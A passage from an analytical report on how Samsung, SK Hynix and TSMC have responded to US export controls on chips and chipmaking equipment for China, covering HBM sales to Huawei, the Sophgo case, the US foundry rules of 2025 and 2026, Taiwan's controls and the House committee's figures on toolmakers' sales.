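The licences were probably not the only cause. A source cited by China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026) said a slowdown in the NAND market had contributed. Prices fell for every type of NAND in November, and TrendForce now expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. SK Hynix had also shelved a stock market listing of Solidigm that could have helped pay for the plants, and a federal tax credit was due to expire at the end of the year. But Solidigm had made the project conditional on the licences, so the project might not have gone ahead without them even in a strong market.

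The episode is some evidence that Washington will hold to its limits when a company offers a large investment in exchange, though a refusal would have been stronger evidence. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, told Reuters that nothing would happen without White House approval, which suggests the decision was political and could have gone the other way.

### Selling memory to Huawei and other Chinese customers

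The companies' sales to China fall under different rules from their plants there. Samsung and SK Hynix can sell ordinary DRAM and NAND to most Chinese customers without a US licence. Huawei is the main exception among large buyers. Both companies stopped supplying it in September 2020, when the United States widened the direct product rule from chips designed by Huawei to nearly any chip made with American technology.

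In September 2023 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's new Mate 60 Pro phone and found SK Hynix memory chips inside. SK Hynix said that it no longer did business with Huawei and opened an investigation. The chips could have come from old stock or a reseller, and makers of mass-produced memory have difficulty tracing either.

HBM is more important. Until December 2024, no US rule stopped the Korean companies from selling it to Chinese customers that were not on any US restricted list. Washington had already made its wishes known in September 2024, when Estevez noted publicly that two of the world's three HBM makers were Korean and said they should use that capability to meet the needs of the United States and its allies.

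Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies had been stockpiling Samsung's HBM since early that year in anticipation of the restrictions, and that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half. Most of the demand was for HBM2E, then two generations behind the most advanced version. Baidu was among the buyers, and Huawei reportedly was too. Samsung could not supply Huawei without a US licence, so Huawei presumably obtained the memory through other companies. SK Hynix had less HBM to sell in China because Nvidia was buying most of its output.

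BIS announced the HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and gave companies until the end of the month to comply. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had obtained about 13 million stacks in total, mostly from Samsung. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses eight, so the stockpile would be enough for about 1.6 million of them:

13,000,000 / 8 = 1,625,000

This is an outside estimate, and Samsung has not published its own figure. If it is roughly right, the stockpile supplied Huawei with memory for AI processors well after the controls began. BIS was partly responsible for the delay, because it chose the date of the rule and the extra weeks. But Samsung knew what the US government wanted and kept selling for as long as the law allowed.

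SemiAnalysis also described how an intermediary got around the new rule by having Samsung's HBM packaged with a cheap processor, using weak solder so that the Chinese buyer could remove the memory and use it elsewhere. This worked because BIS applies separate rules to HBM already packaged with a processor. The account does not show that Samsung knew of the scheme.

Korean HBM has also reached China openly inside Nvidia's products. In July 2024, Reuters reported that Nvidia had approved Samsung's HBM3 for the H20, a processor with reduced performance that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The US government decides whether Nvidia may sell such chips in China, and therefore whether Korean memory can reach China in this way.

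South Korea's trade ministry said it expected the December 2024 controls to have only a limited effect on Korean companies. Seoul does not appear to have added an equally broad HBM restriction of its own. American law is therefore almost the only barrier to selling Korean HBM to China, and little would stop sales from resuming if Washington dropped the control.

### The request not to replace Micron

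On 31 March 2023 China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron, apparently in retaliation for the American export controls. In April the *Financial Times* reported that the White House had asked Seoul to urge Samsung and SK Hynix not to make up the shortfall if Beijing banned Micron's products.

No law required Samsung and SK Hynix to agree. The reason for the request was that a ban on Micron would hurt China less, and Beijing would be more likely to impose one, if Korean suppliers were ready to supply Micron's customers. On 21 May the regulator announced that Micron had failed the review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from it. Micron estimated that about half of its sales to customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong were at risk, or roughly an eighth of its total revenue.

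The South Korean government declined to give the companies instructions. The day after the ban, Vice Trade Minister Jang Young-jin told reporters that Samsung and SK Hynix would make their own judgement. Neither company publicly promised to hold back. Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House China committee, called on the Commerce Department to ensure that no foreign memory maker used its American export licences to take over Micron's business.

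This is a good test of how much cooperation Washington gets in return for the exemptions, because both Korean companies were then working under one-year authorisations that would expire in October and had strong reasons to please Washington. Seoul still would not commit them to restraint. Despite this, Washington expanded their VEU status five months later.

The number of customers Samsung and SK Hynix took from Micron is harder to establish, because memory was in oversupply in 2023 and Chinese makers could replace Micron too. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop selling server chips to data centres in China, where its business had never recovered from the ban. Demand from Chinese data centres had grown quickly since the ban, and Samsung, SK Hynix, YMTC and CXMT had all benefited. The Korean companies therefore very likely replaced some of Micron's sales, but as with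 Tokyo Electron, the amount can't be measured from national sales figures.

### YMTC's patents

YMTC, China's main NAND maker, has been on the US Entity List since December 2022, and American toolmakers cannot equip its advanced lines. Yet Samsung and SK Hynix may need wafer-bonding technology that YMTC owns. For several years YMTC has made its memory cells and the circuits that control them on separate wafers, then joined the two face to face. The Korean companies have mostly built both on the same wafer, which becomes harder as the stack of memory cells grows, because the long high-temperature processing damages the circuits underneath.

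Korean media reported in February 2025 that Samsung had licensed YMTC's patents on this technique, called hybrid bonding, for a future generation of chips with more than 400 layers. Later reports described a similar arrangement with SK Hynix. Neither the terms nor the payments are public.

Such a deal would be legal under the American controls, which restrict what companies supply to an organisation on the Entity List but generally do not stop them from licensing its patents. However, royalties from the world's two largest memory makers would help fund a company that Washington is trying to hold back by listing it.

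Beijing may also seek to control these deals. Downing (2026), in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing*, reported in December that a draft Chinese rule would require a licence to export the bonding technology used in 3D NAND. The draft lists this technology under AI chip design and also covers DRAM, but excludes finished chips and storage drives. Chinese law treats licensing a patent to a foreign company as technology export, so the rule could affect the Korean agreements. It may not apply to licences already in force, and the final text could differ.

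If Beijing adopts the rule, Samsung could need US permission to install new machines at its plant in China and Chinese permission to use a new technique at its plants in Korea.

### Whether the exemptions hold the coalition together

The South Korean government has mostly negotiated with Washington on the companies' behalf. In October 2023 the presidential office announced the expanded VEU status and presented it as the end of a major uncertainty. When BIS revoked the status in 2025, the trade ministry said it had explained to Washington how much the plants mattered to the global supply chain, and promised further talks to limit the damage. Seoul has avoided open objections like the one the Dutch government made to the MATCH Act. It is in a weaker position to object because it depends on American troops for its defence and lacks the equipment exemption that the Netherlands and Japan have.

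Supporters of exemptions argue that Washington cannot ask for Korea's help while damaging Korea's largest companies. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, warns that the United States is placing heavy commercial burdens on the firms whose investment and cooperation it needs, and that Beijing is exploiting the rift. Chinese state media have tried to do so. After the New York plan collapsed, the *Global Times* quoted Chinese analysts who said that American controls were cutting off the money for the factories Washington wants (Ma 2026, *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*). The analysts have an obvious motive for saying this, but Solidigm had told the Commerce Department much the same.

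A second argument for allowing upgrades is that Chinese customers may turn to YMTC if the Korean plants fall behind. According to the research firm Omdia, YMTC's share of the Chinese NAND market rose from 28 percent in 2025 to 38.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's fell from 36 to 33.5 percent and SK Hynix's from 20 to 17 percent. iFeng links the losses to American rules that hinder upgrades. Those rules can't be the whole explanation, because YMTC grew under much stricter American controls. YMTC mainly makes 160- and 232-layer chips, and already produces a 294-layer chip in small quantities. Keeping Samsung's Xi'an plant below 286 layers would therefore deny China little that it can't make itself, though YMTC is still far from making such chips on Samsung's scale.

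Forcing Samsung and SK Hynix out of China could be worse for Washington than exempting them. If SK Hynix sold its plants there, an option it raised in 2022, the buyer would most likely be Chinese and would get working cleanrooms and an experienced workforce.

The first argument against the exemptions is that they make the rules uneven. Lam Research may sell an etcher to Samsung in Xi'an but not a similar one to a Chinese memory maker, on the assumption that a Korean owner will keep the technology to itself. That assumption is reasonable but not certain to hold. In 2023 South Korean prosecutors charged a former Samsung executive with stealing factory designs to build a copy of a Samsung plant at a site 1.5 kilometres from the one in Xi'an. The executive denied the charge, and the copy never went ahead. The designs allegedly came from Samsung's own data rather than from the Chinese plant, so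 closing Xi'an would not have prevented the alleged theft.

Critics can also ask what Washington gets in return for exempting the two companies' plants in China. It does not need the exemptions to stop HBM sales, because the direct product rule already forbids them. It might hope that the companies will hold back in return where no rule applies, but the Micron episode suggests that it got very little such restraint.

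Annual licences are supposed to fix this by giving Washington something to withhold each year. They do give it leverage, but they also make the plants hard to run. Samsung aims to reach 40,000 wafers a month in December 2027, and it will probably need a licence for that year to bring in at least some of the machines and parts. A company in that position has good reason to stay on friendly terms with American officials and to buy from Japanese suppliers whenever it can. Buying from Japan takes business from the American toolmakers that BIS said it wanted to protect.

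The strongest case is for licences to keep the existing plants running. A cutoff would disrupt about two-fifths of Samsung's NAND output, much of it for customers outside China, and would do little to slow YMTC. The case for requiring the companies to renew those licences every year is weaker. BIS could grant them for several years with a published limit on layers and wafers, much as Estevez suggested in 2023, and still cancel them if a company broke the terms. It would lose little leverage, since it was able to revoke VEU status in 2025 even though that status had no expiry date.

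## TSMC: Huawei, chip orders from China and the Nanjing plant

TSMC cut off Chinese customers in 2020, 2024 and 2026, each time because of US law. It complied quickly once it knew what the law required, but in the meantime it made perhaps two to three million AI chips that ended up with Huawei, apparently without knowing who they were for.

### The Huawei cut-off of 2020

When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, TSMC reviewed its products, concluded that controlled US content was below the 25 percent de minimis threshold, and kept shipping. TSMC had far more to lose than Tokyo Electron, and did not join it in promising that year to give up sales that US law did not clearly forbid. TSMC's 2019 accounts show that an unnamed customer brought in 14 percent of its revenue, or nearly $5 billion. Analysts identify the customer as Huawei, which bought more from TSMC than anyone except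 Apple. In November 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that US officials had repeatedly asked Taiwan's government to restrict TSMC's sales to Huawei, but the sales continued.

The May 2020 rule made TSMC's calculation of US content irrelevant, because the rule covered Huawei's chips based on the machines used to make them. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors in July that the company had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and did not plan to ship it anything after 14 September.

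Huawei bought heavily in the four months in between. TSMC's second-largest customer, again presumably Huawei, accounted for 12 percent of its revenue in 2020, or about $5.5 billion. If the analysts are right, Huawei bought more in eight and a half months than in all of 2019.

TSMC had little room to refuse, because it depended on American equipment and earned about 60 percent of its revenue from North American customers. Defying Washington would have risked that business to keep the 14 percent of revenue that came from Huawei.

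Losing Huawei did not hurt TSMC for long. Its revenue in dollars rose by 31 percent in 2020 and 25 percent in 2021, as other customers took over the capacity Huawei had used. The episode therefore shows that TSMC obeys US law when disobeying it would be ruinous, but gives little evidence of how much business it would give up if it had a choice.

### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei again

In October 2024 TechInsights, the research firm that had found SK Hynix memory in a Huawei phone a year earlier, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor. It found a TSMC-made die, the bare piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and told TSMC before publishing the finding.

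According to Reuters, the die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the bitcoin-mining equipment maker Bitmain. Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time, so TSMC could make chips for it as long as they stayed below the performance limits. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo in mid-October and told the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a report to prove this. How the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei is still not public.

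Estimates of the number of dies vary. Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that government officials had told CSIS of more than two million. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, put the figure at nearly three million, and SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million. Huawei's newer processor, the Ascend 910C, contains two such dies:

2,900,000 / 2 = 1,450,000

Some processors fail during packaging, so the real number would be lower, but it is still close to the 1.6 million that Huawei's stockpile of HBM, mostly from Samsung, could have supplied. Huawei seems to have got both of the hardest parts of an AI processor, in roughly matching quantities, from companies in countries that Washington relies on to withhold them.

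The Huawei connection was not the only legal problem. Huawei's published speed for the original Ascend 910 is 320 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is 160 trillion multiply-and-adds. BIS's formula gives such a chip a total processing performance of:

2 × 160 × 16 = 5,120

The limit is 4,800. If the dies made for Sophgo were about as fast, the October 2023 rule would have required TSMC to get a licence to supply them to any Chinese customer, even one with no link to Huawei.

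### The American investigation

In April 2025 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC and could fine it $1 billion or more. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through Sophgo. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions, so on that estimate it would be about $1 billion. That would be more than three times Seagate's record fine under the Huawei rule, but only about 1 percent of TSMC's 2024 revenue.

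TSMC said it was cooperating and had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. No fine or settlement appears to have followed. A billion-dollar penalty would be awkward for the US government, which has spent years persuading TSMC to invest in Arizona.

The US government acted sooner against the customers. In early November 2024 it sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below, and TSMC told them it would stop from 11 November. In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* quotes the official reason, the companies' part in developing advanced chips that help China build advanced weapons. The *South China Morning Post* reported that month that TSMC had also dropped PowerAIR, a Singapore customer, after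 a review of its clients.

### Whether TSMC should have noticed

TSMC's defence is that its place in the supply chain as a foundry limits what it can know about who ends up using its chips and for what. The company gave investors this warning in its annual report for 2024.

BIS has accepted much of this argument. In explaining its January 2025 foundry rule, it noted that contracts may prevent a foundry from analysing a customer's confidential design file, and that a chip's performance is hard to work out from such a file anyway. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may also not know what else goes into the finished product. For example, a customer can order a modest-looking die and have a packager combine several.

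The warning signs that BIS gave foundries in 2023 were not much help. BIS told foundries to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. It later concluded that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits, so a customer could order a restricted chip that did not show this warning sign.

Heim was less forgiving, telling Reuters that TSMC should not have made an AI chip for a Chinese company at all, given the risk that it would end up with a restricted buyer such as Huawei. The size of the order supports his view, since two or three million large AI dies is a lot for a fairly obscure designer. TSMC could have asked which data centres were buying them. Its 7-nanometre lines also had spare capacity in 2023. That gave it a commercial reason not to ask too many questions, though nobody has shown that this affected its checks.

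TSMC most likely checked what the rules required and accepted plausible answers. It did not want to supply Huawei, and it acted within days of learning about the die. But its willingness to comply had no effect until someone opened the processor, and by then Huawei had enough dies for a year or more of production.

### The January 2025 foundry rule

BIS published the foundry rule on 16 January 2025, four days before Joe Biden left office, and foundries had to comply from the end of the month. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes it and the AI Diffusion Rule as a pair. The foundry rule remained in force after the AI Diffusion Rule was dropped.

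The BIS rule reversed the burden of proof. Previously, a foundry could rely on the customer's description of a chip unless something looked wrong. It must now presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted data-centre chip. BIS started from the node because a foundry always knows which process it is using, whatever the customer tells it.

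The original rule let a foundry overcome the presumption in any of these ways:

- Trusted designer: the company that designed the chip is on BIS's approved list, or counts as "authorised" because it is based in Taiwan or certain allied countries, has no Chinese parent, and agrees to let the foundry report on it to BIS.
- Packaging by the foundry: the foundry packages the chip itself outside China and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
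- Packaging by an approved company: one of 24 packaging and testing companies on another BIS list gives the same confirmation.

The list of approved designers initially had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, MediaTek and Boeing. None was from mainland China, because BIS bars companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. It says they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. A Chinese designer could therefore use only the two packaging routes.

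The transistor count in those routes is an estimate, which BIS defines as:

approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

Density here means the number of transistors a process fits into a square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million, so a 600-square-millimetre AI die has about 55 billion transistors and fails the test. A 100-square-millimetre phone processor on a 5-nanometre process, at about 138 million per square millimetre, has about 14 billion and passes. The foundry or packager must add up the transistors on all the dies in a package, so splitting a large processor into two smaller dies does not help it pass if both go in the same package.

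For packages without HBM, the rule raises the limit to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, presumably because ordinary chips will keep getting denser.

This was a sensible compromise for phone chips. In May 2025 Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, launched the XRING O1, a processor it designed itself and that TSMC reportedly makes on a 3-nanometre process. Xiaomi says the chip has 19 billion transistors, well under the limit.

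The test was much easier to get around for AI chips. At 7 nanometres, a fairly large die of about 330 square millimetres can fit under the limit of 30 billion transistors. A designer could stay below that limit and compensate by connecting many processors in a data centre. A source told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026 (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Reuters could not verify the arrangements, but the packaging routes would be the obvious way to get that access.

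### The November 2026 rule

The gap was known for months before BIS closed it. In June 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked BIS to stop foundries from making custom AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries (Taipei Times, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole*, 2026). BIS had just confirmed that selling finished processors to such subsidiaries required a licence. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed out that front companies might still order their own chips from TSMC.

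BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, three days after BIS filed it. Most of the rule concerns data centres, and BIS did not mention foundries in its press release. The foundry changes are one item in the rule's summary, but they have probably had the quickest practical effect.

The rule closes both packaging routes to designers located in China or with an ultimate parent there. It does the same for several other countries, including Russia, and for five that BIS considers likely transit points for smuggled chips: Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia that keep each chip under the transistor limit and have it made in Korea or Taiwan.

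Only the trusted-designer route remains for these companies. A genuine Singaporean designer can apply for BIS's approved list, but a mainland Chinese designer can't, so its foundry needs a US licence for practically every logic chip at 16 nanometres or below. Proving that the chip is for a phone no longer helps, except perhaps in arguing for the licence.

Before 19 November, TSMC could ship Xiaomi's phone processor after packaging it in Taiwan and confirming that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. If Xiaomi orders another batch now, TSMC must presume that the same chip is meant for a data centre and wait for a decision from BIS.

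TSMC immediately halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below until customers obtain US licences, according to The Straits Times. Its guidance generally limits the affected Chinese designers to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips that use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Staff must also look more closely at where a customer operates, who its parent and main shareholders are, who packages its chips and how the chips are shipped. These checks also apply to orders placed through companies in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan.

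Some of this seems to go beyond the new rule. The presumption doesn't cover an ordinary 28-nanometre chip, however it is packaged. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also paused shipments to some developers outside China while it reviewed their compliance. The company has good reason to be overcautious after the Sophgo case.

Samsung also suspended some shipments. The *Financial Times*, as relayed by 박, named Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance among the Chinese customers of Samsung's foundry. Samsung and five other Korean companies are on the list of 24 approved packagers. They can still vouch for chips from designers in most countries, but not from those in China or Southeast Asia's main chip hubs, so Korea's packaging industry could lose some business too.

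### Whether the new rule is too broad

The main complaint about the rule is that it treats many harmless chips as dangerous. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, points out that the 16-nanometre generation is more than a decade old and that chips for phones, televisions and cars use it or its successors. If BIS takes months over each licence, Chinese electronics makers will have good reason to move their designs to SMIC, and TSMC will lose customers that posed no risk.

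A customer can't lie to a chipmaker about which process node it is ordering. Sophgo could misdescribe its chip and its buyers, but it could not hide from TSMC that the chip used a 7-nanometre process or that Sophgo was Chinese. Under the 2026 rule, those two facts would have been enough to stop the order.

The effect on SMIC is also uncertain. Its capacity at the most advanced nodes is limited, and Huawei needs it for AI processors. Phone-chip designers who leave TSMC would compete for the same production lines, which could reduce the number of AI chips China makes in the short run, but over several years the extra orders would help SMIC expand. BIS could avoid most of the damage by licensing phone and car chips quickly, so it is too early to judge how harmful the rule will be until its first decisions are known.

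The rule is weaker against a customer that hides its ownership. A front company in Japan or Taiwan with a concealed Chinese parent could pose as an authorised designer. The foundry has to complete a form on such customers, but a careful front company would pass most of its checks, which cover whether the company is genuine, whether it or anyone else in the deal is on a US restricted list, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

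BIS always meant to replace this light check with its own vetting. Under the 2025 rule, designers had until 13 April 2026 to apply for the approved list. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. After that date, a company can count as authorised only for the 180 days after it applies. The weakest part of the system should therefore largely disappear in 2027, if BIS keeps up with applications and does not extend the deadline again.

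The rule itself could still change. It is an interim rule, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

### How fast TSMC reacted

| Event | TSMC learned of it | Supplies stopped | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei rule | 15 May 2020 | 14 September 2020 | Four months |
| Sophgo's dies in Huawei processors | October 2024 | Mid-October 2024 | Days |
| US letter on AI chips | Early November 2024 | 11 November 2024 | Days |
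| Closing of the packaging routes | 16 November 2026 | By 19 November 2026 | Three days |

The time TSMC took to react to US controls mostly reflects how much time Washington gave it. In 2020 BIS let foundries finish and ship chips already in production. In 2026 it allowed only a conditional 30 days for certain shipments already on their way. TSMC stopped roughly when it had to in both cases, which is why its reactions seem to have become much faster.

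The Sophgo case is different because no rule change prompted TSMC to act. TSMC responded within days of learning about the die, but Huawei had already collected millions of them, and an outside laboratory discovered this, not TSMC or BIS. For a foundry, detecting a disguised customer quickly matters far more than complying quickly with a published rule.

### Taiwan's own controls

Until 2025 Taiwan left most restrictions on chip exports to China to the United States. It had its own licensing system for "strategic high-tech commodities", but its list of restricted buyers did not include China's best-known chip companies. On 10 June 2025 its International Trade Administration added Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries, among 601 organisations from China, Russia, Iran and elsewhere. Taiwanese companies now need a government permit to export controlled goods to them.

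Taiwan's permit requirement for exports to Huawei came six years after the US put the company on its Entity List and nearly five years after TSMC's last authorised shipment to it. The requirement changed almost nothing for TSMC, which US law already prevented from supplying Huawei. It mattered more for smaller Taiwanese suppliers. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that several of them were helping to build and equip chip plants linked to Huawei in Shenzhen, with work such as cleanroom construction and wastewater treatment. The effect on these suppliers is still limited, because the requirement covers goods on Taiwan's control list and much of their work involves ordinary equipment and services.

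The listing makes the controls more durable, because a Taiwanese supplier of controlled goods would still need Taipei's approval if Washington allowed sales to Huawei again. South Korea has no comparable barrier to HBM sales. But Taiwan's list applies only to named buyers, so it would not have blocked Sophgo's orders in 2023 any more than the American list did.

Taiwan controls its chipmaking know-how much more strictly than its chip sales. The government has long required TSMC's plants abroad to use older processes than its plants at home. Officials used to describe the required gap as one generation, but since late 2025 they have spoken of two. An amended industrial law gives the economics ministry stronger powers to block overseas investments on national security grounds. Under the National Security Act, anyone who passes core technologies to China or another foreign power faces up to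 12 years in prison. These technologies include the know-how for making chips at 14 nanometres and below.

These laws differ from American ones and don't always serve American aims. The generation gap applies to TSMC's plants in Arizona as well as to any plant in China. Taiwan's leaders see the island's dominance in making the most advanced chips as part of its protection, because it gives other countries a reason to care what happens there. Washington would like more of those chips to be made in the United States.

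Taiwan and the United States agree on keeping TSMC's best technology out of China, but Taiwan wants to keep it from everyone else too, and has enforced the rules against a company from an allied country. In 2025 prosecutors charged several people, including a former TSMC engineer who had moved to Tokyo Electron, over the theft of secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre process. In December they charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary with failing to prevent it. Tokyo Electron had dismissed the employee and said it had found no sign that the company was involved.

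### The Nanjing plant

Like the Korean memory plants, TSMC's plant in Nanjing needs US permission to bring in American equipment. It got a one-year authorisation in October 2022 and validated end user status in 2024. Washington cancelled that status effective 31 December 2025. On 1 January 2026, TSMC announced that it had an annual licence, which kept the plant running, but it will need another for 2027.

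This licence matters much less than those for Xi'an or Wuxi. Taiwan's economics ministry puts Nanjing at about 3 percent of TSMC's total capacity, and a large part of the plant makes 28-nanometre chips, which are not advanced enough to fall under the American controls on advanced plants. Losing Nanjing altogether would barely affect TSMC's finances, so Washington has little leverage over the company there, though it has plenty elsewhere.

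The November 2026 rule may cause the plant more trouble than the change of licence did, because the presumption also applies to deliveries within China and the 16-nanometre threshold covers part of Nanjing's product range. TSMC can still make 28-nanometre chips there for Chinese designers, but it now needs the US government's permission to supply the same customers in China with 16-nanometre chips made at the plant.

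## Measuring the gaps between US and allied controls

One way to measure alignment is to compare how each country's law would treat the same order on the same day. Suppose a Chinese plant that makes 7-nanometre chips wants a new etcher, a spare part for an old one and a visit from an engineer. An American supplier needs a licence for all three. A Japanese supplier may need one for the etcher, depending on its specifications, but probably doesn't need one for the part or the visit. Counting the machines on each country's list would miss most of this difference.

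### Five sets of rules

The dates in the table show when a rule took effect or, where the position is unclear, when that was still the case.

| | Goods | Buyers | Servicing | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Over three dozen types of advanced tool, for all of China (Oct 2022 to Dec 2024) | Entity List buyers (SMIC since Dec 2020); any advanced plant (Oct 2022) | Licence for work at advanced plants (Oct 2022) | Licence for US parts for advanced plants and for Chinese toolmakers (Oct 2022) |
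| Netherlands | Newer immersion scanners, some deposition tools (Sept 2023); older scanners (Sept 2024); inspection tools (Apr 2025) | All buyers outside the EU, case by case (Sept 2023) | Licence for controlled software and know-how, but apparently not for labour (Sept 2023) | Licence for specially designed parts (Sept 2023) and output upgrades (Apr 2025) |
| Japan | 23 types of tool (July 2023); more in Sept 2024 and May 2025 | All destinations, with easier terms for 42 (July 2023); separate weapons-related list (835 names, Oct 2025) | Licence for restricted technical data only (July 2023) | No general control on ordinary parts (July 2023) |
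| South Korea | US rule covers the most advanced Korean-made tools (Dec 2024) | US rule covers some listed buyers (Dec 2024) | Korean rules unclear (Dec 2026) | Korean rules unclear (Dec 2026) |
| Taiwan | US rule covers the most advanced tools (Dec 2024) | Permit for controlled goods to listed buyers, including Huawei and SMIC (June 2025) | Ordinary services not covered (June 2025) | Permit for controlled parts to listed buyers (June 2025) |

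The buyers column has one of the widest gaps, because no ally matches the American rule on advanced plants.

Chipmakers need some tools at every node, and *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 study by the House Select Committee on the CCP, calls these tools "node-agnostic". Banning their sale to all of China would also hit ordinary chip production, so Washington restricts them only for particular buyers and plants. A Chinese company can order such a tool for an old production line and then move it to an advanced one. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) argue in *The Lithography Loophole* that lithography controls should depend on what a machine can produce, because a buyer's declaration of its plans is easy to get around.

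Chinese chip plants need spare parts, and Chinese toolmakers need components for their own machines. US rules restrict sales to both, but Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, said there were "many parts that Europe and Japan can backfill" (quoted in Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*). A European or Japanese component sold to a Chinese toolmaker could end up in a machine that competes with ASML's or Tokyo Electron's.

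The table compares licence requirements, which governments can apply strictly or leniently. The US applied its requirement for SMIC fairly leniently. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained one toolmaker's 196 applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates from 2021 to 2024. BIS approved 110, refused 22 and returned 32 without a decision, and the other 32 were still pending. BIS approved 39 of a second toolmaker's 66 applications and refused five. The approvals were very likely for older kinds of equipment, which BIS had said it would consider case by case. Without comparable Dutch and Japanese figures, it is impossible to say whether those governments are more lenient.

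### The House committee's study

The committee asked ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the five largest chipmaking toolmakers, for data on their Chinese business. Together they make an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment by sales. The data covered their financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025, and the committee assumed it was accurate.

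The five companies earned $38 billion in China in 2024, including servicing. This was 39 percent of their worldwide revenue and 66 percent more than in 2022, which implies a 2022 total of about $23 billion. The $38 billion seems to include sales to foreign-owned plants such as Samsung's in Xi'an, since the committee counted revenue from plants based in China.

The companies' accounts give a rough split of sales to China between American and allied firms. According to Caixin's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025), China provided 36 percent of ASML's revenue and 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's. At the committee's exchange rates, that is about $11.6 billion and $5.8 billion, which leaves $20.6 billion of the five companies' sales there for the three American companies. The American companies therefore sold more to China than the two allied companies,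 though each group earned nearly two-fifths of its revenue there.

The difference was in the customers. The committee also counted sales to "restricted" companies, those already on a US government list at the time of the sale.

| | Sales to China, 2024 (estimate) | Sales to restricted companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | $11.6 billion | $2.98 billion | 26% |
| Tokyo Electron | $5.8 billion | $1.23 billion | 21% |
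| Three US toolmakers | $20.6 billion | $0.79 billion | 4% |

After 2022, the American toolmakers' sales to restricted customers fell by 56 percent, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's more than tripled. These figures are the best public evidence that allied toolmakers kept supplying customers that American ones were giving up.

Most of the tripling came from the general growth of the two companies' business in China, since these sales rose by only 50 percent as a share of their Chinese revenue. Some of the rest may be relabelling of existing customers. The US added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, for example, so steady orders from it would have counted as unrestricted for most of 2022 and restricted afterwards. The committee also used three lists, and only the Entity List limits exports. The other two concern investment and links to China's military, so an American toolmaker could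 sometimes have made the same sale without a licence.

The American companies look less restrained if one counts all customers listed by February 2025, including those added after the sale. By that measure, restricted customers provided 20 percent of Lam's and KLA's combined worldwide revenue in 2024 and 19 percent of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's. Applied Materials' data was not comparable. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies listed by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that some of these newer customers were standing in for the restricted ones.

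American toolmakers seem to have followed the list fairly closely, but the list was late. Early figures for 2025 suggest that allied companies' sales to restricted customers had also begun to fall, though they were still above the 2022 level.

ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* reported that the $38 billion of purchases broke no law. The committee itself alleged no violations, but it did not investigate whether there had been any.

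### Chinese import data for 2025 and 2026

China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose 4 percent in 2025 to a record $51.1 billion, according to Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025*. They rose despite the American controls of December 2024 and the Dutch and Japanese controls of spring 2025, though the controls may have changed what China bought. Caixin's *Japan’s Chip Exports to China Surge as Bilateral Trade Rebounds* (2026) reported that shipments from Japan fell.

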